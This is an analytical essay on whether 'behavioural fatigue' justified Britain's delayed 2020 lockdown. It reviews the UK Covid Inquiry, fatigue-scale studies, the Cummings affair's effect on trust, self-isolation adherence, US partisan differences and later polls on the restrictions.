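On 9 March 2020, two weeks before the first lockdown, England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, told a press conference that any restrictions would have to last through the peak of the epidemic. If the government started too early, he said, "people will understandably get fatigued". Three days later Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, said that people told to stay home too early would get fed up just when they most needed to stay there. Harvey (2020, *Behavioral Fatigue*) thinks both men had received the same advice and tries to find out who gave it.

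Vallance chaired SAGE, the committee of scientists that advises the British government in emergencies. In its minutes for 13 March, the day after Vallance used the argument in public, the committee noted some evidence that people find quarantine harder to keep to the longer it lasts, and added that "the evidence is not strong but the effect is intuitive." It knew of no comparable evidence for distancing.

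Behavioural scientists were the obvious source, because they had an unusually prominent place in British policy. Sanders, Tosi and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons From the UK's Lockdown*, explain that David Halpern sat on SAGE as head of the Behavioural Insights Team, often called the "nudge unit". Another group of behavioural scientists, known as SPI-B, advised the committee. But as Harvey recounts, nobody claimed the idea:

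- Members of SAGE and SPI-B said it hadn't come from them.
- Halpern gave an interview that strongly implied he was the source, but his team later said that the concept had come neither from it nor from SPI-B.
- An unnamed senior official said that Whitty was the main advocate, partly because he had seen patients fail to finish their prescriptions.
- A Downing Street spokesperson, answering for Whitty, said he had been concerned about timing, and that SAGE had agreed to weigh the effect of measures against how long the public could keep them up.

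By 16 March, 681 behavioural scientists, including Harvey, had signed an open letter to the government. They were not convinced that enough was known about behavioural fatigue, or that it applied in such exceptional circumstances, and they asked the government to publish its evidence or reconsider. They also warned that carrying on as normal would make the danger seem less urgent and could weaken even simple precautions such as hand-washing. They objected to the government basing a high-risk strategy on something nobody had shown, but didn't deny that people tire of restrictions. Harvey reported later that year that the government had never produced the evidence.

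Sibony (2020), in *The UK COVID-19 Response*, asks why officials singled out fatigue when better-documented tendencies might matter as much. Many people underestimate their own risk, and some do the opposite of what they are told, so compliance could be poor from the first day. Fear of the disease could keep compliance high, as could a law that spares people from deciding each evening whether to see their friends. Nobody knew what the net effect would be. Sibony speculates that, under time pressure, advisers may have settled on the behavioural argument that best fitted what the medical experts already favoured.

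### The Inquiry and the cost of a week's delay

Harvey expected that only an official inquiry could settle where the idea came from. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on these decisions, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), in November 2025. It says that SPI-B, the Behavioural Insights Team, and other behavioural and communications staff in the Cabinet Office and Downing Street had overlapping jobs. Hallett, the inquiry's chair, found that this overlap sometimes left nobody accountable for advice, and gives the advice on behavioural fatigue as an example. The government also made too little use of SPI-B.

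A leading modeller told the Inquiry that links between SPI-B and the group modelling the epidemic were "non-existent initially". This gap was serious because the case for waiting combined predictions about how people would behave and when infections would peak. According to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, the Inquiry uses the heading "Flawed scientific advice" for its discussion of the advice ministers received until 14 and 15 March.

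Dawn's *UK Covid probe faults ‘lack of urgency’ for ‘thousands of deaths’* reports the Inquiry's estimate, based on modelling, that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000. Neil Ferguson, of the Imperial College modelling group, had earlier estimated 20,000. The Inquiry rejected the view that the government should not have locked down at all.

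An estimated 23,000 people died because of the delay, and concern about fatigue was only one reason for it. The BBC lists others from the Inquiry's report: experts on SAGE were cautious about a lockdown and didn't know how widely the virus was spreading, and Whitty did not want Britain to be the first country to give up trying to contain it. Nobody knows how many of those deaths the government would have prevented by ignoring the argument about fatigue.

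Any such estimate also depends on how people would have behaved a week earlier. With fewer deaths in the news, they might have complied less. Many were already avoiding each other in the week before the lockdown, so an earlier order would have changed their behaviour less. A model that leaves out these points would overstate the number of lives an earlier lockdown could have saved.

In Trust the Evidence's *The Covid Inquiry*, a physician who opposes lockdowns complains that the Inquiry quoted the estimate without examining how uncertain such modelling is. That is a reasonable complaint about a single figure, but the post offers no estimate of its own, and when infections are growing exponentially, a week's delay does great harm on most plausible assumptions. Trust the Evidence's *The Covid Inquiry’s Contradiction* argues that an earlier and harsher lockdown would have scared more people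 away from medical care they needed. This harm is real, and a count of COVID-19 deaths leaves it out. The post also predicts that compliance would have been stronger at first under an earlier lockdown, so it does not claim that people would have refused to stay home.

### Three separate claims

The British argument combined three claims: that compliance falls the longer a restriction lasts, that weariness causes the fall, and that a government should start restrictions later because compliance will fall.

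The evidence supports the first claim for distancing but not for masks, which more people wore as time went on. A fall in compliance can't establish that fatigue caused it, because compliance can also fall when the danger falls or the costs rise. Harvey suggests that people may also miss their friends more as the months pass, listen more to acquaintances who object to the rules on principle, or see less news about the virus and wrongly conclude that it has become less dangerous.

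During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, researchers surveyed Hong Kong residents 13 times between April and November and found that distancing declined while hygiene measures stayed fairly stable. People may have tired of the more burdensome measure, but their worry about infection also declined over those months, which could explain the change without fatigue.

The third claim doesn't follow even if the first two are true. Suppose 1,600 people catch a virus this week, and the weekly number doubles without restrictions and halves with them. Suppose people will comply for exactly six weeks and then stop completely. The table shows new infections in each of the next seven weeks.

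| Week | Restrictions start now | Restrictions start a week later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 200 | 800 |
| 4 | 100 | 400 |
| 5 | 50 | 200 |
| 6 | 25 | 100 |
| 7 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,625 | 6,350 |

Both governments have 50 infections in week 7, but the one that waited a week has had almost four times as many in total. It also needs six weeks of restrictions to bring infections down to 50 a week, while the one that started immediately needs five. If people will put up with restrictions only for a limited time, that is a reason to start early. According to Dawn, Hallett similarly said that with earlier restrictions, the compulsory lockdown could have been shorter or might not have been needed.

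Waiting makes more sense if most people will catch the virus whatever the government does, and the aim is only to spread infections out so that hospitals can cope. Restrictions that begin too early may then just postpone the peak until people have stopped complying. British strategy was close to this until 16 March. Harvey explains that the government wanted to slow the epidemic rather than reverse it, and expected immunity to build up once about 60% of the population had been infected. It changed course after modelling showed that this would lead to about 250,000 deaths and far more critically ill patients than the health service could treat. Once the aim was to bring infections down, even someone who firmly believed in fatigue had little reason to wait.

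### What the critics deny

Harvey argues that "behavioural fatigue" should mean a specific mechanism, like the tiring of a muscle. People would then feel exhausted by a restriction, recover after a break from it, and need a longer break if the restriction had been harsher or had lasted longer. If people stop complying because they are bored, lonely or less worried, Harvey doesn't count it as fatigue.

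Harvey found little evidence of such a mechanism from earlier epidemics, and some evidence against it. Of 21 Canadians interviewed about their ten days of quarantine during the 2003 SARS outbreak, some had stayed in past their release date, and some kept avoiding crowds afterwards. In a study of 333 Canadian nurses, those who had spent longer in quarantine avoided patients and work more the following year. But Harvey acknowledges that the nurses may just have lost enthusiasm for their jobs. Fear that persists after ten days of quarantine is also weak evidence of how people behave in the ninth month of distancing.

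Officials might instead have reasoned from other kinds of behaviour, and Harvey considers three:

- Patients often stop taking medicines, but they do so because they forget, feel better or misunderstand the instructions. There is no evidence that taking the medicine has tired them out.
- A once-popular theory called ego depletion holds that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs out with use. Large attempts to repeat its main findings failed.
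- People who have fled from several hurricanes that never arrived are less likely to leave the next time. They may be exhausted, but they may also have reasonably concluded that evacuation orders exaggerate the danger.

Harvey argues that people in a lockdown have more reason to keep complying than people told to evacuate, provided they realise that their caution is working. Staying home reduces infections, whereas evacuating doesn't stop a hurricane.

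Harvey concludes that behavioural fatigue "is not a real phenomenon". His evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody had shown it to exist and that it was too uncertain to guide policy. Sibony also criticised the government for relying on such an uncertain idea, but thought that fatigue "may well exist".

Other critics looked at the pandemic itself. Michie, West and Harvey distinguished tiredness, impairment and distress as three senses of fatigue. *Considering the Role of Behavioural Fatigue in the COVID-19 Lockdown Debates* (Khanal, Schmidtke and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michie and colleagues found no support for any of the three across the COVID-19 lockdowns. Reicher and Drury attributed low self-isolation to a lack of means rather than fatigue, and a survey from the first British lockdown that Khanal and colleagues cite supports them. People with less than £100 in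 savings were three times less likely to report self-isolating than people with £25,000 or more.

Khanal and colleagues also worry that treating fatigue as inevitable blames individuals for lacking grit and suggests that governments can do little to help. This is a good reason to be careful with the idea, but it doesn't show whether people get tired.

Harvey proposed testing for fatigue by comparing continuous restrictions with on-off ones. Ferguson and colleagues had suggested the on-off kind in March 2020, with restrictions starting when intensive-care cases passed one threshold and stopping when they fell below another. If people recover with rest, they should comply better after a break than they would have without one, and worse compliance would count against fatigue. No government ran the two policies side by side. Most people's compliance did recover in Britain's second wave, as we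 would expect if they had rested over the summer, but the return of the danger could also explain it.

### Measuring weariness

The World Health Organization treated pandemic fatigue as real and important. It said the signs were that growing numbers of people weren't following the rules and were making less effort to stay informed. But if falling compliance is the sign of fatigue, fatigue can't also explain why compliance fell. To avoid this circularity, researchers have to measure how tired people feel separately from how they behave.

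Lilleholt, Zettler and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, measured pandemic fatigue with a questionnaire. They define it as a gradually emerging state of weariness and lost motivation to follow health advice and keep informed. People usually give up an activity because they no longer feel like making the effort, long before they are incapable of it, so they don't claim that people lose the ability to comply. The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different things. Harvey denies that complying uses up some inner resource, while Lilleholt and colleagues argue that people feel weary and that this affects what they do.

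The Pandemic Fatigue Scale has six statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three are about information, such as being sick of hearing about COVID-19. The other three are about behaviour: feeling strained by the rules, being tired of restraining oneself to save the most vulnerable, and losing the spirit to fight the virus.

Lilleholt and colleagues used the scale with 34,582 people. Roughly 16,000 Danes and 18,000 Germans answered repeated cross-sectional surveys, and about 650 more Danes took part in a panel. Average fatigue rose from October 2020 to March 2021, then fell until September 2021, though in Germany it plateaued first. This pattern changed little when the researchers adjusted for cases, deaths, the speed of the virus's spread and the strictness of the rules. Fatigue therefore doesn't simply build up for as long as a pandemic lasts.

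People who felt more fatigued also reported complying less. The table shows the share of the variation in each behaviour that fatigue scores account for, controlling only for survey date. These shares are calculated from the effect sizes that Lilleholt and colleagues report.

| Behaviour | Denmark | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping informed about the pandemic | 14% | 12% |
| Keeping a distance | 4% | 10% |
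| Hygiene | 4% | 7% |
| Wearing a mask | 1% | 5% |

The link between fatigue and keeping informed is partly a result of how fatigue was measured, because half the scale is about being fed up with the subject. When Lilleholt and colleagues also adjusted for trust, perceived risk and other factors, the shares fell to between 0.2% and 6%.

If weariness causes people to comply less, the same person should comply less when she is more tired than usual. Lilleholt and colleagues tested this with the Danish panel and found very small links for hygiene and keeping informed, but none for distancing or masks. Lasting differences between people mattered more, with those who were consistently more tired than others also complying less throughout. Some of these people may have disliked the restrictions from the start.

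The researchers point out that many people were probably already tired by October 2020, which would have left less of a rise for the surveys to detect and may partly explain the weak result. But fatigue scores were more closely related to low trust in institutions than to anything else in the surveys. Someone who says he is tired of restraining himself to save the vulnerable may be exhausted, or he may think the government is asking too much of him.

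### What the experiment shows

Surveys can't easily show whether fatigue lowers compliance or whether people who have stopped complying say they are tired to justify it. Lilleholt and colleagues therefore ran an online experiment with 1,854 Americans and analysed the answers of 1,584. They randomly assigned participants to write a few sentences about things that had motivated them to take precautions over the previous two weeks, things that had demotivated them, or, in the control group, ordinary events. Participants then filled in the Pandemic Fatigue Scale and said how strongly they intended to keep their distance, wear masks, practise hygiene and stay informed.

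| What participants wrote about | Average fatigue (1–7) | Average intention to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Things that had motivated them | 3.08 | 5.94 |
| Ordinary events | 3.29 | 5.86 |
| Things that had demotivated them | 3.55 | 5.65 |

Thinking about discouraging things made people feel more fatigued and weakened their intention to comply. Their intentions were 0.21 points lower than the control group's, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Because participants didn't choose what to write about, differences in personality or politics are unlikely to explain the result. But after assigning participants to groups, the researchers excluded 245 people for writing too little. If this removed more of the least motivated people from one group than from another, the remaining groups would no longer be fully comparable.

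The experiment doesn't show that fatigue caused the weaker intentions. A participant who writes that nobody in his town wears a mask any more, or that he has been vaccinated and no longer worries, reminds himself of reasons not to take precautions. Those reasons could both weaken his intentions directly and raise his fatigue score, even if fatigue had no effect on his intentions.

Lilleholt and colleagues distinguish fatigue from a lack of motivation. In their example, someone who skips distancing because she doubts that it works is unmotivated, while someone who gives up exhausted after several weeks of distancing is fatigued. They acknowledge that their writing task changed only motivation and did not directly make people exhausted. It therefore can't show that months of following rules wear people out. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, though Lilleholt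 and colleagues think this unlikely. And an intention stated minutes after a writing task may not last long enough to affect behaviour.

### Korea, China and the first British lockdown

Lee and colleagues used the same scale in March 2023, after three years of the pandemic. Fatigue averaged 3.67 out of 7 in South Korea and 3.47 in China, higher than in earlier studies but still below the neutral point of 4. The average respondent didn't quite agree with most of the statements about being worn out, even after years of strict rules. Koreans agreed most with the statement that they were tired of COVID-19 discussions in the media, at 4.28.

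In both China and Korea, people who were more fatigued wore masks outdoors less often. In China they also washed their hands and avoided crowds less, and in Korea they wore masks indoors less. But fatigue was not linked to staying home when unwell in either country. This fits the critics' view that isolation depends more on whether people can afford it than on fatigue. Lee and colleagues recommend access to paid sick leave.

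If restrictions wear people out by disrupting their lives, the people whose lives were most disrupted should be the most fatigued. This was true in China, but in Korea those people were slightly less fatigued than others. However, the Chinese survey asked how much worse life had become, while the Korean one asked how much it had changed or been disrupted. In both countries, people who thought that precautions worked and that they could manage them were less fatigued. People were surveyed only once, so the results can't show whether confidence protects people from fatigue or fatigue reduces their confidence.

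The British officials' prediction was about the first weeks of a lockdown, which is the period Khanal and colleagues studied. They reanalysed daily YouGov surveys from April 2020, in which 17,962 people reported how far they had cut down on seeing friends and family, going to work and using public transport. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average began just below 4 and fell by about 0.001 a day, or 0.03 over the month. Worry about the virus fell by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. They also cite a King's College London survey of 2,250 people, in which over 70% of even the group most resistant to the government's measures said they kept two metres from people outside their home.

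So people had not given up after a month, but it is much harder to say whether the tiny decline reflects fatigue. Khanal and colleagues found that how well informed people felt about the rules helped predict their behaviour the next day, while how worried they were did not. They conclude that governments could have supported compliance by explaining the rules better.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. The test used 30 daily averages that hardly changed, and it couldn't detect a cause that builds up over weeks, as fatigue is supposed to. The surveys also had no question about how tired people were. And the researchers had to leave out almost two thirds of the original respondents, mostly because a question about work or public transport didn't apply to them.

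### What is left for fatigue to explain

Weariness can be part of the explanation based on danger and burden. If following a rule becomes more unpleasant each week, its burden grows, as it does for someone whose savings are running out. Weariness differs in what would relieve it. A few weeks off would help someone who is tired of staying home, but would do little for someone who stopped because she no longer thought the virus dangerous.

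Petherick and colleagues found that changes in the rules and in deaths leave most of the worldwide decline in distancing unexplained. Fatigue may account for some of the unexplained part, but that part also includes the effects of financial hardship, weaker enforcement, less fear of the disease and lower expectations of what other people would do. The unexplained part is therefore an upper limit on the effect of fatigue, and the true effect is probably far smaller.

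Two other findings are evidence against the idea that people grew tired of precautions in general. Mask wearing rose while distancing fell, so any fatigue must have applied mainly to the more burdensome rules. Distancing also levelled off after several months and partly recovered late in 2020. If people had been growing steadily more tired, it should have kept falling.

Many people became tired of the pandemic, which probably made some of them a little less careful, particularly about seeing others. But the evidence doesn't show that fatigue was a main cause of the decline. To test this, researchers would have needed to follow the same people for months, record their fatigue, perceived risk, hardship and actual behaviour, and compare places that had a break from restrictions with similar places that did not. None of the research suggests that governments can predict when people will tire,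 which they would need to know before delaying restrictions for that reason.

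## Trust, fairness and party loyalty

People who still see the danger and aren't worn out may stop cooperating because they lack the money to follow the rules, see officials break them, or hear from politicians they support that the rules are unnecessary. Much of the evidence on money and officials' rule-breaking comes from Britain, and much of the evidence on party loyalty comes from the United States.

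### What one journey did to confidence

On 22 May 2020, two British newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had broken the lockdown. In late March he had driven 420 km from London to a family estate near Durham with his child and his wife, who had suspected COVID-19. Other officials had broken the rules before him, but Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright (2020) point out in *The Cummings effect* that he was the first who didn't promptly apologise and resign.

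The three researchers were already running a large survey, so they could compare answers from before and after the news. Between 24 April and 11 June, 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales completed it 220,755 times. Respondents rated their confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic from 1 to 7. People in England rated the British government, while people in Scotland and Wales rated their devolved governments, which set their own lockdown rules.

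In England, average confidence in the government fell by about 0.4 points between 21 and 25 May, according to The Sunday Post's *Public trust in government fell after Cummings Durham trip*. It fell fastest around 25 May, when Cummings defended himself on television. The drop was about 7% of the scale, half the size of the rise in trust after Denmark announced its lockdown.

The Cummings affair very probably caused the sudden fall in confidence. Bad news about the virus should also have lowered confidence in Scotland and Wales, but there was no similar fall there. People also didn't lose confidence in the health service or in their ability to get food and medicine. Confidence in the British government had dipped after it announced on 10 May that England would start to reopen, but it had then been stable or rising slightly for almost two weeks before the sudden fall.

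It is less clear how long the effect lasted. By 17 June, nearly four weeks after the news, confidence in England had not recovered, and the gap with Scotland and Wales was still growing. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Significant rise of 'no confidence' in government's handling of COVID-19*, from 28 weeks into the study, Fancourt says the loss of confidence could also reflect high case numbers and a belief that the government had mismanaged the pandemic.

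In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to non-peer reviewed survey about the Cummings effect*, the sociologist Robert Dingwall finds the result credible, although the panel wasn't strictly representative. He thinks the journey may have been the last straw after earlier breaches by public figures. He contrasts Cummings with Scotland's chief medical officer, whose forced resignation in April may have limited the damage. If he is right, the government lost more trust by keeping Cummings than it would have from the journey alone. Two incidents in different places can't establish that, but it fits the timing of the fall in trust.

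### Whether people copied the rule-breaking

Compliance was already declining before 22 May. Fancourt and colleagues found that over the next three weeks, the decline in England differed increasingly from the decline in Scotland and Wales. But England was reopening while the other two nations kept their lockdown rules and messages, so compliance might have diverged even if Cummings had stayed in London.

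Phone records have the same problem. In *Has there been a "Cummings effect" on lockdown compliance?*, Calcea (2020) reports that driving and walking increased sharply in Apple's data while the story was in the news, but warns that a causal link is harder to prove. Another possible explanation is that people in England had been allowed unlimited outdoor exercise since mid-May.

For *Public compliance and COVID-19*, Jackson, Bradford and colleagues (2020) asked a panel of just over 1,000 people in ten British cities about the Cummings affair, in a survey round on 2–4 June. Some 96% had heard the story, and of these, 84% thought Cummings's actions were unjustified and 68% were angry about them. In the whole sample, 84% agreed that people in power bend the rules when they need to, but only 16% thought it was all right to do so themselves.

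People who thought they could bend the rules reported less distancing and were less willing to cooperate with contact tracers. They also tended to believe that people in power bend the rules. But people who were angry with Cummings reported more distancing than others. Jackson and colleagues suggest that he may have both spread cynicism and served as an example of how not to behave.

Both links could also run the other way. Someone who missed a funeral to obey the rules has more reason to be angry at an official who ignored them, and someone who has been seeing friends all along has a reason to say that everyone bends the rules. At least 90% still said that they often or very often kept two metres from friends, neighbours and other shoppers. These self-reports probably overstate compliance, but there is no sign that large numbers of people stopped following the rules.

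Later stories were about gatherings at 10 Downing Street, the prime minister's office. In May 2020, staff met in the garden for what Prime Minister Boris Johnson called a work event. City, University of London's *What was everyone else doing while Downing Street was hosting work gatherings* (2022) describes people looking through old photographs to see how they had spent that month. The rules had kept some of them from dying relatives. King's College London's *Trust in government fell in second year of Covid* (2022) reports that trust in the government to tell the truth and do the right thing fell in the pandemic's second year, especially among older people and voters for Johnson's Conservative Party. Yet half the public said the pandemic had made them appreciate the need to obey rules, even ones that restricted their freedom.

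### Confusing rules

Some people broke rules because they didn't know what the rules were. Jackson and colleagues found that people were less sure in early June than in mid-May about whom they were allowed to meet. Between those dates, England began replacing one simple instruction with a set of exceptions. The slogan also changed from "Stay Home, Protect the NHS, Save Lives" to "Stay Alert, Control the Virus, Save Lives". It is much harder for people to tell whether they are being alert enough than whether they are staying at home.

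Hallett's report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found a weakness in how the government organised advice on its messages. A committee set up for the 2009 swine flu pandemic had advised on both behaviour and communication. When the government created SPI-B, its behavioural science advisory group, in February 2020, it left communication out of the group's remit, considering it an operational matter. Hallett thinks officials confused the messages, which were the government's job, with the behavioural science behind them, which should have stayed with the scientists.

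The rules also changed often. Between mid-September 2020 and early January 2021, England limited social gatherings to six people, introduced three regional tiers of restrictions, replaced them with a national lockdown, returned to the tiers, added a fourth tier and locked down again.

In the English panel studied by Boehm and colleagues, people who found the government's advice clearer trusted it more. Those who found the advice very clear trusted the government to control the virus in 79% of their answers. The share fell to 51% for "fairly clear", 17% for "not very clear" and 3% for "not at all clear". A link remained after the researchers adjusted for party and other attitudes. But these figures may overstate the effect of clear wording, since people who already distrust a government may be quick to call its advice confusing.

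To follow a rule about isolating with symptoms, people also need to know the symptoms. From late May 2020 to January 2021, only 51.5% of British survey respondents identified cough, fever and loss of smell or taste as the main ones, and the share barely changed.

### Intending to isolate and doing it

That figure comes from Smith, Potts and colleagues (2021), *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK*, which used 37 surveys to study what people did when they fell ill. The researchers later found errors in how they had identified repeat respondents and social class. In a 2022 correction with the same title, they confirmed that the main findings hold. The figures here are corrected.

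About 70% of people without symptoms said they would not leave home at all if they developed them. But of those who had symptoms between late October 2020 and late January 2021, only 42.5% had stayed in throughout the ten days the rules required. That figure may be too high, since some were only a few days into their isolation when they answered.

A cruder measure, which counts anyone who has gone out since falling ill as non-compliant, gives a compliance rate of 20.2% for April 2020 to January 2021. It wrongly includes people who went out only after their ten days were over. In the last survey, compliance among the same 83 people was 31% on the cruder measure and 52% on the better one. *Understanding adherence to self-isolation in the first phase of the COVID-19 pandemic* cites estimates of about 25% for March 2020 and 18% for August. The August figure matches the one that Reicher and Drury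 used, and it probably understates compliance for the same reason.

Different people answered the two questions, so the gap between 70% and 42.5% doesn't mean that more than a quarter of people failed to do what they had intended. Those with symptoms were about ten years younger on average and reported more financial hardship. People who have to go out to work are more likely both to catch the virus and to find it hard to stay home.

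On the cruder measure, workers in key sectors, such as health care and food supply, had about half the odds of isolating compared with other workers. Men, younger people, people in financial hardship and people in households whose main earner did manual work were also less likely to isolate. People with degrees were less likely to isolate too, which is hard to explain by a lack of money.

The better measure gives weaker evidence that hardship kept people from isolating. On a hardship scale from 3 to 15, people who fully isolated averaged 10.0 and those who didn't averaged 10.2. Among key workers, 37% fully isolated, compared with 45% of other workers. Neither difference passed the researchers' strict test of statistical significance, though the sample was only a third as large as for the cruder measure.

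The reasons people gave for going out also suggest that money was only part of the problem.

| Reason for not fully isolating | Share giving it |
|---|---|
| To buy groceries or visit a pharmacy | 21.5% |
| To go to work | 15.8% |
| To shop for other things | 15.6% |
| Symptoms were temporary | 15.2% |
| To get medical care for something else | 15.0% |
| To walk or exercise | 14.8% |
| Symptoms were only mild | 14.5% |
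| Thought it unnecessary to stay home | 13.2% |
| Too bored | 12.2% |
| To help or care for a vulnerable person | 11.9% |
| To meet friends or family | 11.3% |

Sick pay could help people who went to work, and food deliveries could help those who went shopping. Neither would do much for someone who thought a mild cough wasn't a reason to stay home. Some of these trips also carried little risk. *Intention to adhere to test, trace, and isolate during the COVID‐19 pandemic* cites interviews in which people left home to exercise outdoors but kept away from others.

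Smith and colleagues conclude that money and practical help would probably increase isolation, but they didn't compare people with and without such support. More people isolated after October 2020, but infections were also rising, so the trend can't show whether any particular policy worked. Other studies have linked isolating to having savings and to receiving help from others during isolation. Support would therefore probably narrow the gap, but we can't tell from these correlations by how much.

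### How compliance in the United States came to follow party

Early in the pandemic, President Donald Trump and other Republican officials sometimes played down the virus, while Democrats stressed its dangers. Partisan media largely repeated their own side's message. In an early survey reported in *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes*, Democrats were more worried than Republicans and more likely to say they were distancing.

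Gollwitzer, Martel and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one that surveyed Germans about lockdown scenarios, looked for the same division in mobility data in *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes*. Between March and May 2020, American counties that had favoured Trump in the 2016 presidential election reduced their movement and their visits to non-essential businesses less than counties that had favoured Hillary Clinton. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the gap grew over time and persisted under stay-at-home orders. Infections and deaths later grew faster in the pro-Trump counties.

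Johns Hopkins' *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes*, a review of the study, urges caution because partisanship and distancing are both hard to measure. Many Republican counties are also rural, so people there may have to drive further for food and may have had fewer infections that spring. Statistical adjustments can only partly account for such differences, and county averages can't show whether the people who kept going out were Republicans.

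Surveys of individuals avoid that last problem. The table shows figures from the Berkeley Interpersonal Contacts Study, as reported in *Partisan differences in health behaviors can impact respiratory disease dynamics*. The mask figures cover only people who reported contacts, and the vaccination figures are from May 2021.

| | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contacts a day | 6.6 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
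| Wore a mask | 54.8% | 53.8% | 65.6% |
| Vaccinated | 57.1% | 60.7% | 74.0% |

The party differences are real but moderate. British adults had almost 11 contacts a day before the pandemic. If Americans had a similar number, Republicans had also reduced their contacts a great deal. On masks, independents were much closer to Republicans than to Democrats.

*A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) used phone records and 13,334 survey responses from April 2020 to February 2021 to compare how careful supporters of each party were. The gap between the parties persisted throughout, even among people at higher risk of death. A 75-year-old who has heard for months that the virus is exaggerated may underestimate both his chance of catching it and how ill it would make him.

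It is harder to show that the leaders caused the division. Gollwitzer, Martel and colleagues found less distancing in counties where people watched more Fox News, a conservative channel, but people choose channels that suit their views. Republicans may also have objected to government restrictions on principle and welcomed politicians who agreed with them. Comparing counties and voters can't separate these explanations. Researchers would have to vary what otherwise similar people hear from their leaders.

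In Denmark, by contrast, every party backed the lockdown, so opposition voters did not hear their own leaders call it unnecessary. But the Danish evidence is about trust and doesn't show whether supporters of different parties complied equally.

In Britain, a Conservative government imposed the restrictions, and opposition parties at times called for stricter ones. Weinberg (2022), in *Trust, Governance, and the Covid‐19 Pandemic*, surveyed the same people in April 2020 and December 2021. Among those who had the government in mind when they answered, political trust fell by 16% for both Conservative and opposition voters, so party loyalty didn't protect the government from a loss of trust.

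### Whether trust produces compliance

People may trust a government because the epidemic is under control, which is partly a result of compliance. In that case, trust and compliance would rise together even if trust had no effect on what people did. Governments often assume that people won't comply without trusting them first, but a correlation between trust and compliance isn't enough to show this.

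There is good evidence that trust follows outcomes. In England, trust in the government was lowest when cases were highest and highest when they were low. *Social and political trust diverge during a crisis* cites research from China in which political trust fell with greater regional exposure to the virus. It also cites a study of several countries that found less trust among people who had been in contact with someone with symptoms.

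Weinberg found that people who were less satisfied with the government's handling of the pandemic had lost more trust in politicians since April 2020. Those who had lost more trust were also less likely to wear a mask "all" of the time in December 2021, days after the government announced that masks would again be compulsory in most indoor public places. Unvaccinated people had lost almost twice as much trust as vaccinated people, though only a tenth of the sample was unvaccinated.

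Two rounds twenty months apart can't show what changed first. People who hated masks may have lost trust in the government because it required them. People who had lost trust for another reason, such as the scandals, may also have judged the whole response more harshly in hindsight.

Trust in the government and trust in other people can also affect behaviour differently. In the first study in *How Political and Social Trust Can Impact Social Distancing Practices During COVID-19*, political trust on its own did not predict distancing. But among people with little political trust, those with more trust in other people distanced less. They may have been more sociable, with no trusted authority telling them to stay apart.

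The Cummings affair comes closer to a test, because it lowered trust suddenly without changing how dangerous the virus was. If compliance depended heavily on trust, it should have dropped suddenly too. Fancourt and colleagues describe a sudden fall in confidence, but for compliance they describe a decline that was already under way and a gap that widened over three weeks, while England was also reopening. The loss of trust could still have had a slower effect on compliance.

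The following winter is also hard to reconcile with a strong effect. Most people's compliance recovered in Britain's second wave, although trust in the government was very low around the new year. The Reuters Institute's *Communications in the coronavirus crisis* likewise found that trust in key institutions fell between April and August 2020, while most people still said they were behaving cautiously.

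Trust probably matters more when complying means relying on the government. People can avoid a crowded bar without trusting ministers, but they need some trust to give a contact tracer their friends' names. Smith and colleagues found that 79% of people without symptoms would probably or definitely share such details if they tested positive. Among those who would not, the most common reasons were not knowing whether the data would be secure, doubting that the system was accurate, and not knowing what would happen to the data.

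## How publics judged the restrictions afterwards

Living under restrictions could make people more willing to accept them again, because they know they can cope, or less willing, because they know how hard it is. In surveys from 2024 and 2025, most people in Britain and the United States still thought most of the measures had been right, and more Britons said they would comply better next time than said they would comply worse. These surveys don't show a general refusal to accept restrictions again, but an official Australian inquiry was much more pessimistic. All these judgements rest partly on unreliable memories of the pandemic.

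### Too strict or not strict enough

In October 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 9,593 US adults about the restrictions on public activity in their own area. 44% thought the restrictions had been about right, 38% thought there should have been fewer and 18% thought there should have been more (Tyson, Lipka and Deane, *5 Years Later*, 2025). Among Republicans, 62% would have preferred fewer, compared with 15% of Democrats. Most Democrats (59%) thought the level had been about right, and about a quarter wanted more. People were judging different rules, and Republican-led states generally had lighter ones, so the gap between the parties would probably be wider if everyone had lived under the same restrictions.

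In Britain, by contrast, more people thought the government had been too lenient than too strict. In YouGov's *While the public say the Conservatives handled the pandemic badly*, a survey from March 2025, 35% said the government had not been strict enough, 33% said the balance was about right and 22% said it had been too strict. Half of the voters for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, thought it had been too strict. Half of Conservative voters thought the balance was about right, while Labour voters most often said the government had not been strict enough (47%).

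Anger at a government is therefore a poor measure of opposition to restrictions. In the same survey, 56% said the government had handled the pandemic badly. Of that group, 45% thought it had been too lenient, and only 32%, or about 18% of the public, thought it had been too strict.

In November 2025 YouGov asked 7,507 British adults whether the government's initial response had been "too quick, too slow or about right". Some 63% chose too slow and 6% too quick. The poll came a day after Hallett's inquiry report criticised the delay, so news coverage may have raised the 63% figure. Someone could also think the response was both too slow and too strict, if they believe an earlier start would have made a long lockdown unnecessary.

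### Regret about particular measures

In March 2025 YouGov also asked 1,134 American citizens which measures had been right. The table compares their answers with those from Britain. A dash means the survey didn't cover the measure.

| Measure | United States: right | Britain: right |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation for travellers from high-risk countries | – | 88% |
| Masks in public places (indoors only in the US question) | 68% | 78% |
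| Payments to citizens (US) or to keep staff on the payroll (Britain) | 65% | 76% |
| Working from home where possible | 71% | – |
| Social distancing | 70% | – |
| National lockdowns | – | 71% |
| Closing schools | 60% | 66% |
| Closing nonessential businesses | 47% | – |

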